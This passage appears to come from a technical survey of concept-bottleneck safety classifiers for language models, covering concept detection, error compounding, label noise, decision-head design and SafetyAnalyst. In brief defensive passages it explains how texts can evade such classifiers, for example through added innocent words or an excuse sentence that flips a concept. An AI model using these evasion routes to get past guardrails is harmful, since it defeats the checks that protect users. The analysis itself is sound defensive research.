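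Human labels are also hard to repeat. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, Mun and colleagues, 2025) lists plain mistakes, subjective disagreement and uneven expertise as sources of error. Taking several judgements per label averages out the plain mistakes, but it does not help when most annotators misread a definition in the same way.

A concept's name means what a competent reader takes it to mean, so human judgement is the standard for checking cheaper labelling methods. Even a developer who lets a machine label everything needs a few hundred human labels to measure how often the machine is wrong.

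### Asking a language model

A language model can answer a yes-or-no question about each concept. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a safety classifier with 3 billion parameters that works this way. The classifier takes an instruction, a question in ordinary words, and the content to judge, and answers in one pass through the network. A developer can change the question without retraining the model, but checking a text for 50 concepts requires 50 questions.

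Scoring all the concepts at once is cheaper than scoring them one at a time. In a single pass, the guardrail in *GLiGuard* (2026) scores a prompt or response for 14 categories of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies (tricks for getting round a model's safety training). Fixed rules then produce the verdict. The guardrail also scores the safety of the prompt and response directly, so it isn't a bottleneck. Another way to save money is to train a small detector on a sample of texts labelled by a large model. *ExpGuard* mentions HarmBench-Llama, a classifier of harmful model responses that was trained on GPT-4's annotations. A detector trained this way tends to learn the large model's mistakes too.

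A language model can give different answers to the same question because it usually chooses its words partly at random. Asking several times and taking the majority answer makes the score more stable, as does using the model's probability of answering "yes" instead of a sampled answer. The score can still change if the model is replaced or the question is reworded.

The error rate depends heavily on the concept and, according to OpenAI's work on rule-based rewards, on the size of the model. Models may still detect some interpretive concepts well. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025) compared how well GPT-4 and human readers could guess how people had appraised events they described in writing. Judged against the writers' own ratings, GPT-4 did nearly as well as the human readers or slightly better.

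Many projects check their labels much less thoroughly. For *CURE* (2025), which uses GPT-4o to label concepts in human-written reviews, seven people rated the accuracy of ten labels from each of two datasets. All the ratings were above 3 out of 5 for Yelp reviews, but only 70% were for IMDB film reviews. Ten labels per dataset are too few to support the researchers' conclusion that the labels are reliable enough for later steps. Even if all ten are right, the true error rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

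When a language model detects the concepts, the bottleneck makes only part of the system readable. If the model gives "usable instructions" a score of 0.9, a reviewer can trace exactly how that score affects the verdict, but not how billions of parameters produced it. An explanation written by the same model would not settle how it produced the score, just as a guardrail's written rationale does not settle how it reached its verdict. The opaque part of the system now comes before the decision head and makes narrower judgments. This is a real improvement because narrower judgments are easier to check against human labels, but someone still has to check them.

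### Comparing embeddings

Texts with related meanings have similar embeddings. A developer can therefore embed both the text and the concept's description, then compute the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

A concept counts as present in a text if the cosine similarity between their embeddings is above a chosen cut-off. The detector in the Annotator Policy Models compares concepts with language-model responses and other texts in this way. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues describe another text bottleneck, CB-LLM, that also matches embeddings.

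This method needs by far the least computation. The sample of 10,000 texts and 50 concepts takes 10,050 runs of a fairly small model, compared with 500,000 questions to a large one. The labels are also repeatable, since the same embedding model and cut-off always give a text the same label. But changing the embedding model changes all the cosines, so the developer has to set the cut-offs again.

The typical error with embeddings is to detect a concept in a text that only discusses it. "I am going to hurt you" and "he never threatened to hurt anyone" share most of their subject matter, so both may land close to "threatens a person", although only the first is a threat. Embeddings can also miss a single threatening sentence in a long response, because one embedding summarises the whole response and the threat may hardly affect it. Lowering the cut-off catches more of these missed threats but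 also lets in more false matches. Embeddings are therefore probably better suited to detecting "mentions a weapon" than "gives usable instructions", where a few details may separate a harmless overview from a working recipe.

### The Speech Concept Bottleneck Model

The Speech Concept Bottleneck Model, a hate-speech classifier by Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues, is a complete example of a concept bottleneck that uses a language model to detect its concepts. The concepts are roughly 240 adjectives chosen with the help of social scientists, from "derogatory" and "dehumanizing" to "conciliatory" and "fact-based".

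For each adjective, the researchers ask an open language model whether the adjective describes the text. Their best results come from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which they do not train further. The prompt usually begins by telling the model that it is an expert in social psychology, and it includes the preceding comment if the dataset has one. The researchers don't let the model write a reply. They look at its probabilities for the first token (a word or piece of a word) and add up those for the different spellings of "yes":

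score(a, t) = Σ P(v | the question about adjective a and text t),

where v runs over "Yes", "yes", "YES" and so on. If these had probabilities of 0.55, 0.12 and 0.01, the score would be 0.68. No random draw is involved, so asking again gives the same score.

The score is an approximation because it doesn't count replies that begin with phrases like "It certainly does", which the researchers assume they can ignore. They also don't check the scores against human labels, so a score of 0.68 does not mean that 68% of readers would apply the adjective. The method needs access to the model's token probabilities, which is one reason they chose open models.

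It also takes a lot of computation, because every text needs one question per adjective. GermEval, one of the five datasets, has 8,541 posts and so needs about two million questions. The researchers save time by processing the fixed opening of the prompt once and reusing the result.

The decision head starts with a gate that learns which adjectives matter. If v is the list of adjective scores and G is a table of learned weights, the gated scores are

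z = logistic(Gv) × v,

with the multiplication done separately for each adjective. The logistic function gives each adjective a number between 0 and 1. A number near 0 all but removes the adjective, while a number near 1 leaves its score almost unchanged. Because the gates depend on all the scores, the same adjective can count in one text and hardly at all in another. A small neural network then turns the gated scores into a label. With Llama 3.1 scores, adding the gate raised the average macro-F1 from 0.664 to 0.685.

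During training, the researchers can also add a penalty for adjectives that are active in more than one class. This makes the lists of influential adjectives shorter and more distinct, but lowers macro-F1 by about 0.01.

All five test datasets consist of human-written text. The table gives macro-F1 scores, with the best earlier published result the researchers found for each dataset. The last column shows scores for XLM-RoBERTa-large, an ordinary text classifier with about 560 million parameters that the researchers trained themselves.

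| Dataset and task | Earlier result | Adjectives only | Adjectives and embeddings | XLM-RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GermEval: offensive German tweets | 0.718 | 0.781 | 0.768 | 0.786 |
| ELF22: open or covert trolling | 0.640 | 0.693 | 0.685 | 0.680 |
| HS-CS: hate, counter or neutral speech on Reddit | 0.610 | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.572 |
| CONAN: seven kinds of reply to hate speech | 0.620 | 0.630 | 0.714 | 0.746 |
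| TSNH: counter speech on YouTube | 0.717 | 0.739 | 0.763 | 0.781 |
| Average | 0.661 | 0.685 | 0.696 | 0.713 |

The adjectives alone average 0.685, reported as 0.69, and beat the earlier results on every dataset except HS-CS. The comparison with XLM-RoBERTa-large is fairer because the same researchers trained both models on the same data. XLM-RoBERTa-large scores higher than the adjectives on three datasets and lower on two. On average, the bottleneck scores about 0.03 lower, mostly because of CONAN. That is a modest loss for a decision head with about 76,000 parameters, though every text must still go through the detector, which has 8 billion.

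Combining adjectives with transformer embeddings gives a reported 1.8% gain over the smaller transformer that supplies the embeddings, which averages 0.678 alone. This gain shows that the adjectives add something to the embeddings. Measuring what the adjectives omit requires comparing the combined model, which averages 0.696, with the adjectives alone, which average 0.685. That gain is 1.1 points, and it comes from only two of the five datasets. Adding embeddings raises the score by 8.4 points on CONAN and 2.4 on TSNH but lowers it on the other three.

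So the adjectives omit useful information for some tasks. The kind of information is fairly clear in CONAN, where classes such as "facts", "question" and "humor" describe what a reply does more than its tone. The embeddings supply this information, but through a side channel.

Labadie-Tamayo et al. did not measure concept accuracy, but their small user study offers indirect evidence. Fifteen of their colleagues rated the five most influential adjectives for each of eight counter-speech examples. They rated 42% of the adjectives relevant, 30% perhaps relevant and 28% irrelevant. For "humor" and "question", they rated more than 40% irrelevant. The 28% isn't an error rate, because an irrelevant adjective might still be true of the text.

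The other experiment changed the prompt. Giving the language model a different persona, such as a linguist or a content moderator, changed the scores little, with an average correlation of about 0.9 between versions. Adding a definition of each adjective changed them much more, with correlations to the original scores of 0.63 on GermEval and 0.59 on TSNH. Yet macro-F1 barely fell on GermEval, from 0.781 to 0.778, though it fell more on TSNH, from 0.739 to 0.702. Since the GermEval scores could change this much with almost no effect on classification, good classification is poor evidence that each score matches the ordinary meaning of its adjective.

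### How detector errors add up

A bottleneck uses many detectors at once, so even if each is right on 97% of texts, the chance that at least one is wrong on a given text can be high. If each of n detectors is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the probability that all of them are right on a given text is pⁿ.

| Accuracy of each detector | 3 concepts | 10 concepts | 50 concepts |
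|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 97% | 91% | 74% | 22% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 95% |

If each of 50 concepts is scored with 97% accuracy and the errors are independent, 78% of texts will have at least one wrong score. Adding concepts can lower the completeness limit on the classifier's error, but each one can also be scored wrongly.

If a concept occurs in 3% of texts, a detector that always outputs "no" is 97% accurate but never finds the concept. Most harmful concepts are rare in ordinary traffic, so a developer should measure separately what share of true cases each detector finds and what share of its alarms are correct.

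A wrong concept score does not always lead to a wrong verdict. The bird-recognition bottleneck of Park and colleagues scores 112 concepts with 96.5% accuracy. If the errors were independent, all 112 scores would be right on only 2% of photographs, but the model identifies the correct species on 74.3%.

In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent, because the detectors process the same text and often share one underlying model. Slang, sarcasm or an unfamiliar language can cause errors in all of them at once. Detectors for related concepts, such as "threatening" and "intimidating", are also likely to fail together. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues give an example in which the first Reddit comment is crude about women and the second is only a personal insult. Their detector was supposed to score the second comment, but it mixed up the two and wrongly gave high scores to both "sexist" and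 "gender discriminatory".

If the detectors' errors may not be independent, their individual accuracies give only a wide range for how often all of them are right on the same text. Ten detectors that are each 97% accurate could all be right on as few as 70% of texts, if no two ever fail together, or as many as 97%, if they always fail together. For 50 such detectors, the range is from 0% to 97%.

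Linked errors leave more texts with perfect scores than independent errors do, but they can still cause more wrong verdicts. In the running example, a text that discusses a weapon, gives instructions and threatens a person still has a probability of "unsafe" of 0.73 or higher if the detectors miss only one of these concepts. The text gets through only if they miss the threat and at least one other concept. If each detector misses its concept 3% of the time, independent errors let through about 18 such texts in 10,000. If all three detectors always fail together, 300 get through, each with a probability of 0.02 and nothing in its scores to make a reviewer suspicious.

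Testing each detector on its own sample of texts is therefore not enough. Labelling every concept on the same texts shows how often the detectors' errors coincide.

### Training on wrong labels

Errors in the labels also affect training. Park and colleagues measured the effect by deliberately corrupting concept labels in two image datasets, one covering the 200 bird species and the other covering 50 kinds of animal with 85 concepts. They flipped each yes-or-no label with a fixed probability, trained the bottleneck, and tested it on clean data.

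| Labels flipped | Bird species correct | Bird concepts correct | Animals correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 96.5% | 86.5% |
| 10% | 57.7% | 93.8% | 85.5% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 91.6% | 82.3% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 89.1% | 77.1% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 85.4% | 41.9% |

On the birds, flipping 10% of the concept labels lowered task accuracy by 16.6 percentage points, although concept accuracy fell by less than three. Corrupting the species labels lowered task accuracy far less. On the animals, accuracy fell much less until the noise became extreme, so the effect of a given amount of noise depends heavily on the task.

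The accuracy loss was concentrated in about 23% of the bird concepts, which lost more than average, and similar concepts did so each time the researchers repeated the experiment with different random flips. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 39.6% on these vulnerable concepts and 98.6% on the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the prediction were all vulnerable ones. Average accuracy over all concepts can therefore be high even when the model detects the most influential concepts poorly.

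Rarity is a partial explanation. Park and colleagues suggest that noise may obscure rare but informative concepts, and a safety vocabulary contains many rare concepts. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 texts threaten a person. Flipping 10% of the labels leaves 450 of those texts labelled as threats and mislabels 950 others as threats, so only 32% of the texts labelled as threats contain one.

Label noise can also damage the decision head. In the experiments above, the head learned from the same corrupted labels as the detector. When the researchers replaced every concept score with the true value, the model trained on 40% noise still classified only 53.1% of the birds correctly. A developer with a small set of careful human labels might therefore want to fit the head on those, even if the detectors learn from cheaper ones.

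Training both parts together made the verdict more robust to noise but the concepts less accurate. With 40% noise, the jointly trained model still named 50.1% of the birds correctly, but its concept accuracy was 57.3%, not far above chance. Its concept scores must have carried information about the species that the concepts' names do not describe. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for network settings where small changes do little harm, helped less. It raised accuracy on the birds from 50.3% to 54.2% at 20% noise, and from 4.0% to 5.0% at 40%.

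Random flips are only a rough model of a language model's mistakes, which tend to follow a pattern. Park and colleagues tested real machine labels by asking ChatGPT which of the bird concepts apply to each species. They report that its answers matched the human labels 21.8% of the time. That can't be ordinary agreement on yes-or-no questions, where tossing a coin would score 50%, so the figure probably measures some narrower kind of overlap. A bottleneck trained on ChatGPT's labels identified 68.5% of the birds correctly, compared with 74.3% for one trained on human labels. This small drop is weak evidence that ChatGPT's labels were true, because it labelled species and not photographs, and even a wrong list of features can identify a species if every photograph of that species gets the same list.

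The study includes no text data. The researchers expect their findings to carry over to bottlenecks built with language models, but note that suitable datasets with concept labels are not yet established.

### Bounds on label quality

Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, use conformal risk control to offer a guarantee on the quality of language-model labels, which would be valuable if those labels are unreliable. The guarantee is distribution-free, meaning that it holds whatever statistical pattern the data follow.

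They work with images. GPT-3 lists features for recognising each class, such as "goldfish", and an object detector looks for the features of the correct class in each training image. The detector gives each feature it finds a confidence between 0 and 1. The method keeps the features with a confidence of at least 1 − λ, so a larger λ keeps more of them. To choose λ, it sets aside n calibration images and computes their average loss, where a loss is a penalty between 0 and 1 for a poor set of concepts. It then picks the smallest λ for which

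average calibration loss ≤ α − (1 − α)/n,

where α is the highest average loss that the user will accept. With α = 0.2 and 1,000 calibration images, the average must be at most 0.1992. The small subtraction allows for the limited size of the sample. The theorem then states that the expected loss on a new image is at most α.

The guarantee's value depends on which loss it bounds, and Li and Huai bound three. The first is high when the kept concepts match the image poorly compared with the concepts of other classes. The second is high when the kept concepts leave parts of the class's full list unrepresented. The third is high when the kept concepts are too few or too similar to one another. All three losses are computed from embedding similarities, without checking any label against the truth.

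Adding a concept to the set can never increase any of the three losses, even if the concept is absent from the image, so the bounds place no limit on false labels. The method does discard some false labels, such as "yellow eyes" for a bird without them, because it looks for the smallest set that meets the limits, which removes features with low detector confidence. This may well improve the labels, although no theorem guarantees it. On the bird dataset, the full method reached 75.5% accuracy, compared with 74.4% and 63.4% for two earlier methods.

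The guarantee also assumes that the calibration images and new images are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probabilities. This assumption fails for a safety classifier when its traffic changes or when users adapt their wording to get past it. The method also needs the correct class to determine which features to look for, so it can label training data but cannot score an incoming text whose verdict is unknown. Li and Huai tested it only on three image datasets, and neither their bounds nor the noise study has been tried on safety data.

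The same recipe could bound a loss more useful for a safety classifier, the share of present concepts that the detector misses, according to human labels on a few hundred calibration texts. With 500 texts and a limit of 5%, the developer would choose the strictest cut-off that misses at most 4.8% on average in the calibration sample. This would limit the average share of missed concepts, but not false alarms. A detector could meet the limit by doing very well on common concepts while missing a rare and dangerous one most of the time.

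## Turning concept scores into a verdict

A developer can train the decision head on the true concept labels or on the detector's imperfect scores, and can also use errors in the verdict to update the detector. These choices produce the three training schemes that Koh and colleagues compared on images.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Training adjusts the detector g and the head f to make a loss small. L_Y is the loss on the verdict, and L_C is the loss on the concepts, summed over all of them. For yes-or-no labels, a common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer. In the running example, a text given a 0.73 probability of being unsafe has a loss of 0.31 if it is unsafe and 1.31 if it is safe.

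With x for the text, c for its true concept labels and y for the correct verdict, the schemes are:

| Scheme | Detector g minimises | Decision head f minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Σ L_C(g(x), c) | Σ L_Y(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | Σ L_C(g(x), c) | Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with g already fixed |
| Joint | Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)] | the same sum, at the same time |

Independent training fits the head to true labels, but the head is then used on the detector's scores. Suppose that half of all texts give instructions, and that 90% of those texts are unsafe, compared with 10% of the rest. A head trained on the true labels gives I a weight of 4.4. If the detector is right 80% of the time, only 74% of the texts it marks as giving instructions are unsafe (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%), yet the head still gives each of them a 0.90 probability of being unsafe. Sequential training avoids this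 mismatch, as *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) points out, because the head is trained on the scores it will receive. In this example, it would give I a weight of 2.1.

The two weights also mean different things to an auditor. The weight of 4.4 reflects how strongly instructions are associated with harm in the labelled data. The weight of 2.1 also depends on the detector's reliability, so a low weight after sequential training can mean either that the concept matters little or that the detector is poor.

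In joint training, λ sets the weight of concept accuracy relative to verdict accuracy. As λ approaches 0, the concept labels stop affecting training and the model becomes a standard network. As λ grows very large, the result approaches that of sequential training. At values in between, training can move a score away from its label if this improves the verdict enough, which is also why joint training makes the scores more likely to carry hidden information.

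The effect of λ depends on the number of concepts, because L_C is a sum over them. Koh and colleagues chose a λ of 0.01 for the birds and 1 for the x-rays to get the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high. Relative to the task loss, the 112 bird concepts therefore had a combined weight of 1.12, and the ten x-ray concepts had a combined weight of 10.

Their results from 2020 were:

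| | Independent | Sequential | Joint | Standard network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds: share of species wrong | 0.240 | 0.243 | 0.199 | 0.175 |
| Birds: share of concept labels wrong | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.031 | |
| X-rays: typical error in the grade | 0.435 | 0.418 | 0.418 | 0.441 |
| X-rays: typical error in the concepts | 0.529 | 0.527 | 0.543 | |

On the birds, joint training closed about two thirds of the gap between the sequential model and the standard network without reducing concept accuracy. On the x-rays, the sequential and joint models were slightly better than the standard network. The independent model's small lead there is within the variation between training runs. The sequential model also matched the standard network with about a quarter of the x-ray data, which matters when labels are expensive.

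These gaps vary between bottleneck models. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan et al., 2026) collects published results for later bottlenecks on the same bird dataset. Those built on older convolutional networks identified 58.6% to 70.1% of the birds correctly, and those built on vision transformers identified 84.3% to 86.7%. Koh and colleagues' joint model, at 80.1%, falls between the two groups. The figures come from separate papers with different set-ups, so they probably reflect the image networks at least as much as the bottlenecks.

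For text, *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) compared the three training schemes on human-written reviews. Standard language models without a concept bottleneck usually scored highest. The paper used joint training by default because it lets the language model adapt to the concepts and the final label together.

Many safety classifiers cannot use joint training because their detector is a large language model that the developer prompts but does not train. Some developers fit a head to the model's scores, as in the Speech Concept Bottleneck Model, which is sequential training with a detector that was not trained on concept labels. Others write the head by hand, as in PL-Guard.

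### Forms of decision head

The running example uses a linear score, so each concept multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by a fixed factor, whatever the other concepts' scores are. Discussing a weapon multiplies the odds by e^1.5, or about 4.5, and a threat multiplies them by e^5, or about 148. An auditor can therefore interpret each weight separately.

Fitted weights can still be misleading. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate how harmful it would be for an AI assistant to answer each of 150 prompts. They fitted a linear model to predict the ratings from the kinds of harm and the human values that each prompt involved. "Psychological harm" and "social harm" received negative weights, but people probably don't think psychological harm makes an answer safer. A weight describes what a concept adds when the other concepts are also in the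 model, so the negative weight on psychological harm may mean that people rate a prompt lower when its harm is psychological rather than physical.

Negative weights can also be intentional. Add a fourth concept to the running example, E, for an educational context, with a weight of −2:

P(unsafe) = logistic(−4 + 1.5W + 3.5I + 5T − 2E).

If the developer forbids negative weights, the best the head can do with E is to ignore it, so its weight becomes zero. (Refitting would also change the other weights a little, which the example leaves out.) A third option is a list of rules, here "unsafe if T, or if W and I and not E". The three heads disagree on some texts:

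| Text | Concepts present | Linear score | Non-negative weights | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb recipe | W, I | 0.73, unsafe | 0.73, unsafe | unsafe |
| Museum guide to cleaning an old pistol | W, I, E | 0.27, safe | 0.73, unsafe | safe |
| Threat to a neighbour | T | 0.73, unsafe | 0.73, unsafe | unsafe |
| Threat to a pupil during a history lesson | T, E | 0.27, safe | 0.73, unsafe | unsafe |

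The linear score allows the threat to the pupil because E subtracts the same amount whichever other concepts are present. An educational context is a reason to tolerate instructions but not threats, so the rules apply the exception only in the clause about instructions. Raising the weight of T to 7 would also fix this case for the linear score.

Some policies cannot be expressed as a weighted sum with a cut-off. Suppose a text is unsafe if it discusses a weapon (W) and gives instructions (I), or if it names a private person (P) and gives an address (A). A text with only W and P is safe, such as a news item about a farmer's shotgun, and so is one with only I and A, such as directions to a shop. Flagging the unsafe texts with a cut-off t requires w_W + w_I ≥ t and w_P + w_A ≥ t, so the four weights must total at least 2t. Passing the safe ones requires w_W + w_P < t and w_I + w_A < t, so the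 same weights must total less than 2t. No weights can meet both requirements, but two short rules express the policy exactly.

*Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) describes each AND clause in such a list as a sufficient condition, so one satisfied clause fully explains why the classifier blocked a text. Explaining why a text passed takes longer, because it requires showing that every clause failed. A program can learn the clauses from data, as *Learning Concept-Driven Logical Rules for Interpretable and Generalizable Medical Image Classification* (2025) does with alternating AND and OR layers over concepts in medical images.

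A network can learn so many rules that a reader could check any one of them but would struggle to predict what they do together. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (2025) prints the rules that a network learned from a small standard dataset about cars. The intermediate conditions alone take 23 rules over about 20 yes-or-no features, and the longest rule combines seven features.

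A clause with many conditions may also never apply. *ConceptGuard* (2025), which describes the LLMSymGuard system, tested several rules on prompts to a language model. A rule that required all of its features to fire blocked no harmful prompts. Requiring at least K of them to fire gave an F1 of 0.739, and a threshold on their total firing gave 0.723. The at-least-K rule is a linear score with equal weights.

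A larger neural network can represent any of these policies, including ones where a concept's effect depends on many others. Koh and colleagues used a linear head for the birds and a three-layer network for the x-rays. With hard scores, even a large network is equivalent to a finite table, but 20 concepts already require 1,048,576 rows. An auditor can look up any row and see how the verdict changes when one score changes, but cannot read the whole policy.

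### Heads that only count evidence of harm

A decision head is monotone if raising a concept score can never lower the probability of "unsafe". Non-negative weights guarantee this, because raising one score from s to s′ changes the weighted sum by w(s′ − s), which is non-negative when w is. Rules built only from ANDs and ORs are monotone too. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018) notes that a whole network with non-negative weights over yes-or-no features learns a rule of this kind.

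In a monotone classifier, detecting another concept can never make a text look safer. Like the guarantee that equal scores get equal verdicts, this follows from the form of the head and needs no test data. A developer might want this guarantee to catch texts such as a bomb recipe presented as a chemistry lesson. If the detector gives the recipe E = 1, the recipe has the same scores as the museum guide, and both the free linear score and the rules let it through. The non-negative head blocks the recipe, but it also blocks the museum guide.

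Requiring non-negative weights can substantially reduce accuracy. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) measured this on human-written emails, using the presence of 10,000 common words as features. The ordinary spam filters gave negative weights to innocent words, so a spammer could get every message through by adding seven such words in one dataset and four in the other. Non-negative weights made this impossible, but accuracy on unaltered emails fell from 96.5% to 82.6% in the first dataset and from 99.7% to 93.6% in the second. The constrained filters could no longer use innocent words as evidence that an email was innocent. A classifier with a safety vocabulary may lose less accuracy, since most of its concepts were included as signs of harm.

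The safety classifier loses the ability to count anything in a text's favour. A response that repeats a dangerous request and then refuses it gets no credit for the refusal, and the museum guide gets no credit for its purpose. The developer has to write such exceptions into a concept, for example by replacing "gives usable instructions" with "gives instructions that help someone cause harm". As with any interpretive concept, this moves the judgement into the detector.

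Another way to write in the exception is to reverse a concept. Let N mean "no educational context", so that N = 1 − E. The free linear score then becomes

−4 + 1.5W + 3.5I + 5T − 2E = −6 + 1.5W + 3.5I + 5T + 2N.

Every weight on the right is non-negative, but the verdicts are the same as the original score's, so the bomb recipe presented as a lesson still passes. The head is monotone in N, but a writer can switch N off by adding a sentence. Non-negative weights therefore protect against added excuses only if no concept represents the absence of an excuse.

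The guarantee also applies only to the scores. When Fleshman and colleagues applied the same constraint to a malware detector, adding harmless content to malicious programs should never have helped them evade detection, but 0.6% of the malicious files evaded it this way. The detector had learned to treat the blank filler at the end of short files as slightly suspicious, and the added content replaced some of that filler. Similarly, if an added paragraph lowers a detector's score for instructions, a monotone head will lower the probability of "unsafe".

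A nonlinear score can also be monotone, either in every concept or in only some of them. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023) constructs a neural network that is exactly monotone in any chosen subset of its inputs, with negligible extra computation. A developer could constrain W, I and T and leave E free. This keeps some of the readability of a linear score because, as *MonoNet* (2019) argues, a user of a monotone network knows which direction each input moves the output without considering the other inputs. The size of the effect still depends on those other inputs.

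### SafetyAnalyst

*SafetyAnalyst*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, decides whether a language model can safely comply with a user's prompt. Its concepts are the possible harms and benefits of complying. Harms can only raise its score, and benefits can only lower it.

A language model writes these consequences as a "harm-benefit tree". It lists the people and groups whom a helpful answer could affect, then the actions that could harm each of them, then the effects of each action. It labels every effect with

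- a likelihood: low (under 30%), medium or high (over 70%);
- a severity: minor, significant, substantial or major;
- an immediacy: immediate or downstream.

It does the same for benefits. The harmful actions fall into 16 categories drawn from government and company policies. The 15 types of effect, such as death, financial loss and loss of social order, are based on the moral philosophy of Bernard Gert and John Rawls.

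To make this affordable, the researchers trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one to write harms and the other to write benefits. They trained the copies on trees that five large language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written for 18,901 prompts. The trees contained 18.5 million features in total.

The decision head adds up all the effects in the tree:

H = Σ γ × w(action) × w(likelihood) × w(severity) × w(immediacy).

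Here γ stands for the discounts on delayed effects and on benefits, and benefits are subtracted. A prompt is unsafe if H is above zero. The head has 28 adjustable numbers: 16 weights for the categories of harmful action, two for the likelihood of harms, three for their severity, five for the likelihood and extent of benefits, and the two discounts.

The researchers fitted these numbers to 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, keeping each between 0 and 1. The fitted head gives defamation the highest weight of any action, ahead of harm to children. Low-likelihood effects have almost no weight, "minor" effects have none, and all other severities have equal weight. A benefit counts 7.59% as much as a harm. An organisation that cares about rare disasters would probably object, because a 25% chance of a death counts as low-likelihood and so barely affects H, and a catastrophic, irreversible effect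 counts no more than a "significant" one that people can reverse with effort. A major advantage of the system is that anyone can discover this by reading the weights, whereas an ordinary guardrail might treat rare disasters the same way without anybody noticing.

On public benchmarks of prompts, *SafetyAnalyst* has an average F1 of 81.2, on a scale up to 100. This compares with 71.7 for WildGuard, the best of the nine moderation systems in the comparison, and 81.6 for GPT-4. The average weights each benchmark by its number of prompts, so two large ones make up 88% of it:

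| Benchmark | Prompts | *SafetyAnalyst* | WildGuard | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 88.8 | 99.5 | 100 |
| HarmBench | 159 | 96.1 | 99.7 | 100 |
| WildGuardTest, ordinary | 960 | 90.9 | 91.7 | 93.4 |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial | 796 | 79.6 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
| AIR-Bench | 5,694 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 84.5 |
| SORRY-Bench | 9,450 | 75.4 | 58.2 | 78.2 |

WildGuard is better on the four smaller sets, and its unweighted average is slightly higher, at 87.0 to 86.6. Only WildGuardTest contains harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. A classifier that blocked everything would score perfectly on the other benchmarks, so about 90% of the prompts in the average don't test for needless blocking. These results suggest that the readable system performs about as well as the best guardrails of 2024. It is much slower, taking 6.12 seconds per prompt, or about half that if its two models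 run in parallel, compared with 0.22 seconds for WildGuard.

### Fitting the weights to a community

An organisation can change the 28 numbers by hand or fit them to labels from the people it serves, without retraining the language models. Newer guard models offer something similar. *YuFeng-XGuard*, for example, separates its risk scores from the policy that acts on them, so a developer can change the policy without retraining the model.

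*SafetyAnalyst* can be adjusted by hand in fewer ways than the paper suggests. The paper discusses the prompt "Can you explain how phishing scams work?", which scores −0.05 and so narrowly counts as safe. It suggests that a service for businesses could raise the weight on financial loss until this prompt became unsafe. But none of the 28 numbers belongs to a type of effect. Financial loss has the same weight as a passing bad mood if the action and the other labels are the same, so somebody would first have to add a weight for financial loss.

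*PluriHarms*, which shares several authors with *SafetyAnalyst*, tests the second option. Li and colleagues fitted the weights to ratings of 100 prompts and predicted ratings of another 50. With weights fitted to the raters' average, the typical error was 0.361 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly better than the 0.386 of random guesses. Fitting separate weights for each person reduced it to 0.311. The weights can therefore capture differences between people, but GPT-4.1 predicted ratings more accurately, with an error of 0.263 without seeing any ratings and 0.196 when it saw the same person's ratings of the 100 prompts. This is a hard test for *SafetyAnalyst*, because the researchers chose mostly borderline prompts and the system's score was designed to separate safe from unsafe, not to reproduce a rating. Even so, an organisation that mainly wants to predict its users' judgements would do better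 with examples in a prompt, although its users would then have no list of weights to inspect and dispute.

### Readable weights over generated text

The arithmetic in *SafetyAnalyst* is completely open, but it adds up a language model's guesses about the future. Human raters who checked some of these guesses found 76.5% of the affected people and groups plausible, but only 54.4% of the harmful effects and 56.1% of the beneficial ones. A reviewer who traces a verdict back to a particular harm therefore has nearly an even chance of finding one that an ordinary reader would consider implausible.

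There are also too many effects for a reviewer to read. Multiplying the average numbers of people, actions and effects for a harmful prompt gives about 210 harmful effects and 205 beneficial ones. A reviewer can sort them by their contribution to H, but a small contribution can decide a close case. The phishing prompt would have been classified as unsafe if the model had listed one more harm like the financial loss to businesses, which added 0.07.

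Randomly shuffling the severity labels barely changed the F1 on the ordinary WildGuardTest prompts, from 90.9 to 90.7. Shuffling immediacy reduced it to 90.5, and shuffling the categories of action, which account for 16 of the 28 numbers, reduced it to 88.6. Shuffling the likelihoods reduced it to 82.0. The verdict seems to depend mostly on how many likely harms the language model lists. If so, the verdict is mostly determined while the model is generating that list, and the weights do not explain why it listed twelve likely harms for one prompt and three for another.

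Weights also cannot correct for a harm that the model leaves out. One test prompt asked for a post persuading parents to feed honey to babies under a year old, which can cause botulism. *SafetyAnalyst* did not list any physical harm to the babies. A reviewer who checked the whole tree and every weight would have found no arithmetic mistake, and would have noticed the missing harm only if she already knew that honey is dangerous for infants.

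## Building the concepts inside a language model

*SafetyAnalyst* takes about six seconds per prompt because its language models write out hundreds of possible consequences before the decision head adds them up. It is faster to read concept scores from a language model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for every token. These numbers contain a lot of information about a text before the model starts its reply. One pass through the network can score every concept at once, whereas the Speech Concept Bottleneck Model needs a separate question for each adjective.

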